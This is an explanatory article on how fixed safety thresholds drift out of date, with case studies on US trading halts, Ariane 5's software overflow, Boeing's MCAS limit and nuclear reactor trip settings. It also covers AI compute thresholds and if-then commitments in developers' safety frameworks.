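# Fixed safety thresholds for AI and other systems that grow more capable

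## What a fixed threshold is and how it goes out of date

A safety threshold is a value of some measured quantity, fixed in advance, at which a rule begins to apply. Nuclear reactors shut down at a given power, automated cars may steer themselves up to a given speed, and stock exchanges stop trading after a fall of a given size. AI companies began to adopt thresholds in 2023, and governments have since written some into law. People choose the number to suit the machine or market at the time. When the machine gets better or the market grows, the number stays the same until somebody changes it.

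### Trading halts on the US stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. By the middle of the next day, heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. A working group of federal financial regulators proposed planned halts to replace such stoppages. From October 1988, US stock, options and index-futures trading would halt for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. The Dow was at 2,137 when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, approved the scheme, according to *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1998). The two triggers were therefore about 12% and 19% of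 the index.

The working group knew that triggers set in points would drift as a percentage of the index, and it expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%. But the levels stayed the same for more than eight years, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report. By July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The SEC had been urging the exchanges to act since 1995, and in January 1997 it approved new triggers of 350 and 550 points, which were still less than half the original percentages.

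Both triggers went off for the first time on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. Prices dropped fast when it resumed, and at 3:30 the 550-point trigger closed the markets early, with the Dow down about 7%. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. Every firm that the SEC's staff interviewed thought the first trigger was too low, and most of their traders waited out the halt.

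The early close itself cost one firm more than $1 million, because the firm could not close out an options position. The staff also suspected a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. Stocks in the S&P 500, a broader index, fell by 0.10% a minute in the last 24 minutes of trading, compared with 0.01% a minute that morning. The staff acknowledged that a single afternoon could not show whether the effect was real, because prices were already swinging sharply for other reasons.

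Both the index and the capacity of the exchanges had grown since 1988. Because the index was higher, each point was a smaller percentage of its value. After the 1987 crash, trading of 608 million shares in one day strained the New York Stock Exchange's systems. On 28 October 1997, 1.2 billion shares were traded, and Levitt told senators that the systems were not close to being stretched. A 12% fall was probably less of a threat to trading systems in 1997 than in 1988, so restoring the old percentages would have corrected only for the growth of the index.

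In April 1998 regulators approved triggers for halting trading when the market fell 10%, 20% and 30%, which the New York Stock Exchange converted into points each quarter. These went out of date in the opposite direction, by becoming too high. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the market dropped 9% and rebounded without reaching the first trigger. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the regulator lowered the triggers in 2012 to make them more meaningful for high-speed electronic trading, and had the exchanges recalculate them daily.

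| Date | Triggers | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points | 12% and 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | 4.5% and 7% |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 4.5% and about 7% |
| April 1998 | percentages of the Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| Approved May 2012 | percentages of the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% |

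The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, and whether 7% is the right level is still open to argument. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee had suggested going back to 10%, because selling in Chinese markets had sped up as prices neared a 7% limit, but the exchanges' own study of March 2020 found no such effect. When the New York Stock Exchange asked to make the rules permanent, its first proposal did not require ongoing checks on whether the design still suited the market, so the SEC opened proceedings. The version it approved in 2022 requires the exchanges to report within six months of any halt and to review the rules after any 5% fall.

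### Limits on behaviour, capability and inputs

The trading halts are tripwires, which are thresholds that trigger a response people chose in advance. They also rely on proxies, which are easily measured substitutes for the danger. Regulators in 1988 feared a market with no buyers left. They used a percentage fall as a proxy for that danger, and a number of points as a proxy for the percentage. The safety margin is the gap between the point where a limit takes effect and the point where harm begins. In 1988 the first halt took effect at a 12% fall, roughly half the fall that had overwhelmed the exchanges a year earlier.

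Other limits, including output envelopes, apply all the time. A system's output envelope is the range of actions or outputs that its operators allow, such as a top speed or a list of permitted commands. It restricts what the system does, even if the system is able to do more. A capability threshold is an ability that requires stronger safeguards once an AI model has it, even if nobody has yet used the model that way. Input limits apply earlier, to what goes into making the system. For AI, these limits usually apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

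The quantities that are easiest to measure tend to be the least directly related to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk". A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and flag many large, harmless ones for evaluation, so the brief recommends it only as a first filter. The most direct threshold would limit risk itself, measured as the probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits, for instance on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of failures to calculate from. AI developers have no comparable records, and most have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

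### If-then commitments

A capability threshold becomes a tripwire when a developer commits to a response. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described these "if-then commitments" in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay releasing the model, or even building it, until those safeguards are ready.

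In Karnofsky's worked example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it to the public only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. The scheme had political as well as technical appeal. People who expected such models soon and people who never expected them could sign the same text, because the doubters would have to do little beyond testing.

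It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as biology questions, and argue that a model that fails these would also fail at the real task. To allow for error, they can leave a safety margin, which Karnofsky calls a buffer, by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

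In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for tripwires among abilities that might arrive fairly soon, that call for costly safeguards, and that carry either at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He added that, in principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including delayed benefits. Because an easy test is reassuring only while models do badly on it, he proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.

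Companies began adopting such policies before the theory was finished. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that followed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued for the rewrite that Anthropic (2026) released in February, and he now regards the original strategy of specific commitments as an error and prefers aspirational goals. The rewrite dropped a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous, on the ground that one company's restraint might not make the world safer if its competitors continued. That objection would apply even to a threshold set in the right place. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow, but worried that other companies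 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### How improvement makes a limit too restrictive or too loose

A threshold is too restrictive when it blocks or flags behaviour that is now safe or ordinary, as the 350-point trigger did in 1997. It is too loose when it no longer stops or flags the harm it was meant to prevent. A machine that improves can push the same limit either way, and one multiplication covers both cases:

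expected harm = permitted actions × chance of error × damage per error

Suppose a shop lets a program settle customers' complaints with any command from a short list of refund, replace and cancel. This list is the program's output envelope, and it limits the kinds of action the program can take but not their number or size. In the first year the program takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $100. The owner accepts the ten mistakes a day and their total cost of $1,000.

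Suppose the program improves until it gets only 0.1% wrong, and nothing else changes. It now makes one mistake a day, at an expected cost of $100. The list may have become too restrictive, since the owner could permit ten times as many actions before the expected harm reached the level that seemed acceptable at the start, and is perhaps paying staff to do that work by hand. This is uncertain because the formula leaves out the value of the extra actions, and because a program that is reliable at refunds could be poor at whatever the owner permits next.

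An owner who sees an error rate of 0.1% might well leave the list unchanged and give the program more work. Suppose the program now takes 10,000 actions a day and serves business customers with larger orders, so that each mistake costs $1,000. Ten mistakes a day then cost $10,000, ten times the harm the owner first accepted. The list is now too loose, even though the program's error rate is a tenth of what it was and it has never used a command outside the list. With ten times as many actions and ten times the damage per mistake, the error rate would have had to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%, to keep the daily cost at $1,000.

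Both outcomes have the same cause. People give a machine more and bigger jobs because its error rate is low. So the chance of error goes down while the other two factors go up, and the direction in which the limit fails depends on which change is faster.

The formula gives only an average loss, so its result is the same for a daily loss of $10,000 as for a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing $10 million. The shop might survive the steady loss but be bankrupted by the rare one. This matters for AI because copies of a single program can all make the same mistake at once, which makes the rare large loss more likely than a count of separate small errors would suggest.

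### When the measure stops tracking the danger

Sometimes changing the number can't fix a threshold, because the quantity it measures no longer tracks the danger. This was partly the case in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the later reforms explains that the day's trading hit a large number of individual stocks but was "not broad enough" to set off the market-wide halts. A lower trigger would have caught that afternoon's 9% fall, and regulators did lower it. But an index trigger at any level will miss a collapse in stocks too few or too small to move the index, so the SEC added a second measure. From June 2010, a sharp move in an S&P 500 stock within five minutes would pause trading in that stock. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price.

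Training compute thresholds can fail in the same way. A FLOP threshold works as long as dangerous ability takes a certain amount of computation, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may already allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than people had believed. The easy tests that worried Karnofsky have a similar problem. A low score on a biology quiz is evidence that a model could not guide a novice through making a weapon, but a high score is not evidence that it could. Once models pass the quiz, their scores are neither evidence of safety nor a clear sign of danger. Someone then has to write a harder test, because changing the pass mark does not help.

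Five questions make it possible to compare the limits set for a stock exchange, a reactor and an AI model. What did people fix? What grew afterwards? Did the limit become too restrictive or too loose, or did its measure stop tracking the danger? Who changed it? How long did that take? The trading halts of 1988 were set to trigger when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, and the Dow and the exchanges' capacity grew until that limit was too restrictive. The exchanges changed it after two federal regulators pressed them and the SEC's chairman hinted in public that he might step in. The move to percentages took nine and a half years, although the plan had called for a review every three months.

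## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: limits kept or changed without a new safety analysis

The stock market's trigger levels were public, so anyone could see how far they had drifted, but the limits behind two aerospace disasters were in flight software, where few people had reason to look. Engineers on the European Ariane 5 rocket kept a limit that suited the previous rocket. Boeing's engineers raised a limit fourfold while developing the 737 MAX airliner. Neither group fully reworked the argument for why the old limit was safe.

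### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 swerved off course and broke up, about half a minute after lift-off. The cause was a number too large for its storage format, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, which worked out its orientation and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer used their data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The failure went as follows:

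1. A routine in each guidance unit calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. That format has one bit for the sign and 15 for the size, so it cannot hold anything above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value was too large and the conversion produced an error.
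3. The backup unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any error. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer processed this as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Air pressure pulled the boosters from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

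The rocket's speed was normal for an Ariane 5. The rocket accelerates hard and follows a path on which horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast as on Ariane 4, for which engineers first specified the routine. On an Ariane 4 flight, the same value stayed well below the limit for as long as the routine ran.

Engineers could have added code to catch the error. They had found seven variables that might cause one, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far from the maximum. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The source code did not explain the decision,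 and the explanation was in such a large body of documents that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

The routine aligned the guidance unit by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stood still, so its results after lift-off were meaningless. It kept running because of a problem with Ariane 4's countdown. If controllers stopped that countdown in the last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, which gave ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989.

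Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software, and the board presumed that nobody wanted to change code that worked well. That is often a sensible policy, since changes to working software can introduce errors. But it left the routine running for about 40 seconds of flight on Ariane 5, and the routine brought down the rocket roughly ten seconds before it would have switched itself off.

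Tests could have exposed the problem. The project simulated many complete flights, but with software models instead of the real guidance units. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified and partly because the test electronics could not match the units' precision. The board thought these arguments technically valid but said that relying on earlier use on Ariane 4 carried a definite risk. When investigators later ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory, they reproduced the failure.

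### A tripwire with a dangerous response

The number 32,767 is the largest that the format can hold, and nobody chose it as a safety threshold. It acted as one because the specification required a shutdown after any software error. A more powerful rocket exceeded it while flying normally, so the limit was too restrictive in the same sense as the stock market's 350-point trigger in 1997.

The designers had planned the shutdown for random hardware faults. If a part breaks in one unit, that unit should stop and the other should take over, since both are very unlikely to break at once. But a design error makes both units fail together, because they are identical and receive the same input. The shutdown therefore switched off two working units. The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

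A false alarm on the stock market delayed traders by half an hour and cost them some money. A rocket in flight cannot safely pause, and its guidance unit cannot restart because it can no longer work out the rocket's orientation. The harm from an overly restrictive tripwire therefore depends mostly on the response it triggers. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. The second change would help with errors that nobody had anticipated.

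### Why Boeing raised the MCAS limit

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines, certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in March 2017. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines would affect how the controls felt when the aircraft flew nose-high, so the company added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor measured a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface of the tail.

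At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In late 2012 Boeing used a simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Boeing rated the failure Major, the second-mildest of four grades. Pilots could counter it by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser.

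Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, close to a stall, where the wings begin to lose lift. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and left it at about 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabiliser's full nose-down range was 4.2 degrees. KNKT noted that such adjustments are common during flight tests because engineers find it hard to predict how an aircraft will behave near a stall.

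### What Boeing did not reassess

Boeing reexamined its hazard ratings and left them at Major. It reasoned that a mistaken activation was most serious at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that an FAA spokesman gave the same reason to explain why there was no additional safety assessment. It is unclear how far Boeing tested the low-speed case. According to one part of KNKT's report, pilots tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated the failure Minor, but according to another part, the largest movement they tried was 0.6 degrees.

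The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel's report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the successive versions of the MCAS software requirements. Boeing had analysed single and multiple failures for Revision C, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider range but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, and KNKT thought the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

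The Major rating meant that Boeing's engineers did not have to trace how individual faults could combine, which was required only for failures rated Hazardous or Catastrophic. It also let them run MCAS from a single angle-of-attack sensor. In normal flight, a probability of one in 100,000 per flight hour was acceptable for a Major failure, while a Hazardous one had to be rarer than one in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, and that one sensor had failed, which gives a rate of one in a million. That is a tenth of the rate allowed for a Major failure but ten times the limit for a Hazardous one. One failure is weak evidence for a rate, though, and the same sensor had been more reliable on other aircraft.

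AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that the original design also used accelerometers to guard against mistaken activation, and that Boeing reduced the system's data sources in the same change that raised its limit.

### How repeated activation defeated the limit

The limit applied to each activation separately. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explained that every command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. Pilots could move it back with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees were enough to reach the full nose-down position, whereas it would have taken seven at 0.6 degrees.

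The higher limit also made each activation take longer to reverse. With the flaps up, the electric trim moved the stabiliser by 0.2 degrees a second, according to JATR, so a pilot needed 3 seconds to reverse the old limit of 0.6 degrees and 12.5 seconds to reverse the new limit of 2.5. If a pilot trimmed for five seconds after every activation, that would more than cancel the movement under the old limit. Under the new limit it would reverse only 1 degree of the 2.5, and the stabiliser would reach its stop on the third activation.

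Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation during development. They judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to balance each time. They also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser just over 1 degree. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and JATR found no studies to support the figure. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the alarms that a faulty sensor also causes.

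On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from lift-off, the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and MCAS activated repeatedly once the flaps were up. The captain kept control with long enough trim inputs. The first officer then took over and trimmed too little. He was soon pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds, above the regulatory maximum of 75, while the aircraft kept descending. The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight. MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes 40 seconds that crew needed to find the remedy, which was to switch off the electric trim, and they landed safely.

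Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence of events, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

### The limits in the redesign

The FAA spent more than 22 months on its review and approved these changes to the flight software:

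| | As certified in 2017 | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Both sensors, with a safeguard against a faulty reading |
| Repeated activation | Possible five seconds after each use of the trim switch | Once per high-angle event, until the aircraft returns to a low angle |
| Limit on movement | 2.5 degrees per activation at low speed | Movement stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
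| Wrong stabiliser commands | Pilots had to stop them in time | A monitor across both flight computers detects them and shuts them down |

The new limit on movement is better than a smaller number of degrees per activation would have been, because that number was a proxy for the danger that the stabiliser would overpower the elevator. The redesign limits this danger more directly by preserving the pilots' remaining control however many times MCAS activates. Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing wrote a new document showing how they formed one top-down analysis.

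### The assumptions behind a limit

A safety limit can be trusted only if the assumptions recorded with it still hold. Leaving horizontal bias unprotected was safe if the rocket flew like an Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 project inherited this limit and never examined it for the new rocket. Boeing's limit of 0.6 degrees was acceptable if pilots could quickly undo each activation. Boeing examined the limit and widened it for good engineering reasons, but did not reassess what pilots could undo.

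In both projects, people had worked through the reasoning but recorded it where the next change would not prompt anyone to review it. Boeing kept its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from the system requirements, and JATR saw no obvious way to check that they still held. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board had already recommended, 23 years earlier, that engineers list every implicit assumption about the values in the software, check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use, and treat the documents that justify the code as carefully as the code itself.

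A new analysis would almost certainly have saved Ariane 5, since one simulation with the right trajectory was enough to reveal the fault. It is less clear that a new analysis would have prevented the MAX crashes. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but the panel was judging with hindsight. Boeing had already reviewed its ratings and considered repeated activation, and both times it relied on the same assumption about pilots. A third analysis based on that assumption would probably have produced the same result.

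A review can also miss a hazard if its scope is too narrow. Certification of a modified aircraft covers the changed parts and the areas that the change affects. This left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had carried over from the previous 737. Members of the JATR panel recommended that reviews also cover the areas that affect a change, which would have included the sensors. Ariane 5's guidance unit was also an old part that had become unsafe because of what engineers built around it. Such broad reviews are expensive, but nuclear plant operators accept a formal review of their limits whenever they raise a reactor's power.

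The comparison with systems that learn is limited, because neither machine gained skill by itself. Engineers planned Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch and could have checked every variable against it. Boeing's engineers entered the new stabiliser values in a table, and the change had a revision letter. In each case somebody knew what had increased, by how much and when, so the project could have required a review at that point. The developer of an AI model knows when it has trained a new version, but training can change many abilities at once, including some that nobody specified. Even if a rule required a review after each training run, the developer would still have to run tests to find out which of its old assumptions no longer held.

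## Nuclear reactors: resetting shutdown limits when a plant's power is raised

Before raising a reactor's power, the owner of a US nuclear plant must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission and show that the plant's accident studies still hold at the higher power. The Ariane 5 and 737 MAX projects had no such review. Reactors can be reviewed this way because engineers record how they calculated the instrument's shutdown setting from the physical danger, and can repeat the calculation when something changes.

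### From the safety limit to the setting

Reactor fuel sits in metal tubes called cladding, which keep radioactive material out of the cooling water. A surge in power can damage the cladding. US rules set safety limits on the variables, such as pressure, that matter most for protecting barriers like this one. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees, according to the federal regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36).

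The automatic shutdown, or trip, has to act before the reactor gets that far. To find out how early, engineers simulate accidents in which the trip does not begin until power reaches a certain value, the analytical limit, and check that the barriers survive. Rated power is the heat output that a plant's licence allows. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, the analytical limit for high power is 118% of rated power.

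Operators cannot set the trip at 118%, because the instruments might read low. *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications (ITS)* (2010), a report by the plant's owner, Dominion, calculates the allowance needed for calibration errors, the effect of temperature on the electronics, drift between tests, and the imperfect link between the neutrons detected and the heat the reactor produces. Dominion's engineers square the independent errors, add the squares and take the square root, because these errors are unlikely to all be large in the same direction at once. For one group of six errors, this method gives 5.9% of rated power, compared with 10.9% from simple addition. Including the remaining errors brings the total to 6.3%.

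Subtracting 6.3 from 118 gives 111.7%, the highest setting that the errors allow. Dominion uses 109%, which leaves 2.7 points to spare:

| Level at North Anna | Share of rated power |
|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118% |
| Highest setting that the errors allow | 111.7% |
| Highest acceptable setting when technicians test the trip | 110% |
| Actual setting | 109% |
| Top of the normal operating range | 102% |

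The setting could also be too low. The gap of seven percentage points between 102% and 109% keeps ordinary fluctuations from shutting the plant down. Dominion's method lets engineers raise an overly cautious setting if it would still be far enough below the analytical limit.

Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania has the same analytical limit and setting. Reagan, Tuley and colleagues (2000), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, believed their allowance for that plant would cover the true error with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. They expected the plant's test tolerances to shrink as it bought better equipment, but would not accept worsening equipment as a reason to widen them.

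### Which limits an owner can change alone

The safety limits and trip settings are in the technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence. Engineers derive them from the accident studies, and licence applicants must also submit a summary of the reasons for them.

Section 50.59 of the regulations, also in the eCFR, lets owners make many other changes to the plant and its procedures without first asking the regulator, as long as each change meets certain conditions. For example, it must not change the technical specifications or make an accident more than minimally more likely or more harmful. The owner screens each change and keeps the records.

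Changing a trip setting in the licence requires an amendment under sections 50.90 to 50.92. The public gets 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, and the NRC's staff write a safety evaluation. The owner also assesses whether the change would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that engineers have already studied, could create a new kind of accident, or would significantly reduce a margin of safety. If none of these applies, the NRC can approve the change without waiting for a hearing.

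In 2002, Omaha Public Power District asked to raise the high-power trip at its Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska from 107% to 109% (*Fort Calhoun Station Unit No. 1 License Amendment Request*, 2002). The trip had become too restrictive because water left the reactor core unevenly mixed, and a shift in its flow could make two instrument channels show a rise in power that had not happened. This occurred once in 1989, then six times between June 2001 and February 2002.

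The analytical limit had been 112% since the plant opened in 1973. Engineers then allowed 5.5 points for error, which put the trip setting at 106.5%. By 2002 they calculated the error at only 2.32 points, so a setting of 107% left 2.68 points to spare. The district had been using this margin to cover differences between measured and actual power during sudden changes. New software could simulate those differences for each accident, so the district proposed using 2 of the 2.68 points to raise the setting. The NRC's amended licence pages, *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, give the trip setting as 109%.

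The district answered no to all three questions. Its third answer is the most debatable, since the gap between the setting and the analytical limit shrank from five points to three. The district argued that no margin was lost, because the accident studies had always assumed a trip at 112%. That argument is sound if the new error calculation is right. But a gap larger than the known errors also gives some protection against errors nobody has thought of, and the plant now had less of that protection.

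### Three classes of power uprate

Trip settings are percentages of a reactor's rated power, so when a power uprate raises that rating, the settings rise in megawatts too. Percentages suited the stock market's triggers, but in a reactor they could hide a danger, because the cladding and pipes do not get stronger when the rating goes up. Engineers therefore have to repeat the accident studies for the new power level.

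NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* describes three classes:

| Class | Increase | What usually changes | NRC review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Less than 2% | Better instruments for calculating power | Usually 6 to 8 months |
| Stretch | About 2% to 7% | Instrument settings, but no major equipment | Guided by earlier approvals |
| Extended | Up to 20% so far | Turbines, pumps, generators and transformers | About a year |

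The figure of 6 to 8 months comes from NRC guidance on the smallest class of uprates. The agency has no specific guidance for stretch uprates, because it has already approved most of the ones owners could make. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, refers to a proposed timeline of 12 months for extended uprates.

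Designers gave US reactors spare capacity, and owners have been using it to raise power output since the 1970s. By January 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved 171 of these increases, called uprates, which together added about as much generating capacity as eight new reactors.

### How a better meter buys more power

In the smallest class of uprate, the owner can raise a reactor's power by measuring it more precisely. Operators calculate the reactor's heat output from the flow of feedwater, which the plant turns into steam. If the flow meter reads low, the reactor is producing more heat than they think, so accident studies have to use a power somewhat above the licensed figure. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* explains that a more precise meter reduces this uncertainty.

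Suppose a reactor has a licence for 1,500 megawatts of heat and its power measurement could be 2% too low. Its accident studies must then cover 1,530 megawatts. If a new meter cuts the possible error to 0.4%, the owner can ask for a higher licensed power without changing the studies:

old meter: 1,500 × 1.02 = 1,530 megawatts

new meter: 1,524 × 1.004 = 1,530 megawatts

The owner gains 24 megawatts, or 1.6%. Allowing for measurement error, the highest power the reactor could be running at is the same as before, but it now normally runs closer to that level. The owner has used all the benefit of the better measurement to raise output rather than to increase safety. If the meter is less accurate than its maker believes, the reactor could exceed the power that the studies cover.

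This nearly happened at Fort Calhoun. On 16 January 2004 the NRC approved raising the plant's power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Before the owner had raised the power, Westinghouse told it that the new ultrasonic flow meter might not be accurate enough. On 7 May the owner asked the NRC to restore the old limit, and the NRC did so a week later. Lowering a limit can be much quicker than raising one, since the plant already has accident studies for the lower power.

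### Cracked steam dryers at Quad Cities

In December 2000 Exelon applied for extended uprates at two Illinois plants, Dresden and Quad Cities. NRC (2001) announced the approval about a year later. Each of the two reactors at Quad Cities was allowed to raise its output from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat, an increase of 17.8%.

These reactors boil water inside the reactor vessel and send the steam to a turbine. On the way, the steam passes through a dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets. The dryer has no safety function, but it must not break up and send fragments into the vessel or the steam pipes.

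Unit 2 began running at the higher power after an outage in March 2002. In June a cover plate broke off its dryer, and steam carried pieces down the main steam line, as NRC (2004) reported in a notice to other plants. Exelon fitted thicker plates with stronger welds. In May 2003 the steam became too wet again, and inspectors found cracks about 90 inches long in another part of the same dryer. That autumn the dryer in Unit 1 also failed. It lost a piece of metal measuring up to 6.5 by 9 inches, which left marks on a pump and was not found in an extensive search. Exelon concluded that the piece had ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

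The faster steam had made the dryers vibrate until the metal cracked from fatigue. Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* attributes the damage to an unexpected acoustic resonance. Exelon blamed the first failure on "a lack of industry experience and knowledge" of such vibration, as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2004). The campaign group called the uprate an experiment, and said the industry had learned from the 2002 failure how to patch the problem but not how to prevent it. The same dryer failed a second time, which supports that criticism.

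The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would stop a plant from shutting down safely. But vibration at Unit 1 had also damaged a relief valve, and the NRC noted that a plant might depend more on such valves at higher power.

None of this required Exelon to exceed its new power limit. The review had concentrated on major safety equipment, and the NRC acknowledged that it and the owner had paid less attention to parts without a safety function and to smaller components of safety systems. The review also relied on precedent, much as Ariane 5's engineers had. According to a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, Exelon used General Electric's generic methods, which the agency had already accepted for uprates at three other plants.

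### What changed after the failures

According to a 2002 NRC staff memo, the agency's advisers had questioned how well the staff documented their reviews of Quad Cities and two other plants, and whether the staff needed a standard plan for reviewing uprates. In December 2003 the NRC issued the review standard it still uses for extended uprates. The advisers' questions probably influenced the standard at least as much as the broken dryers did.

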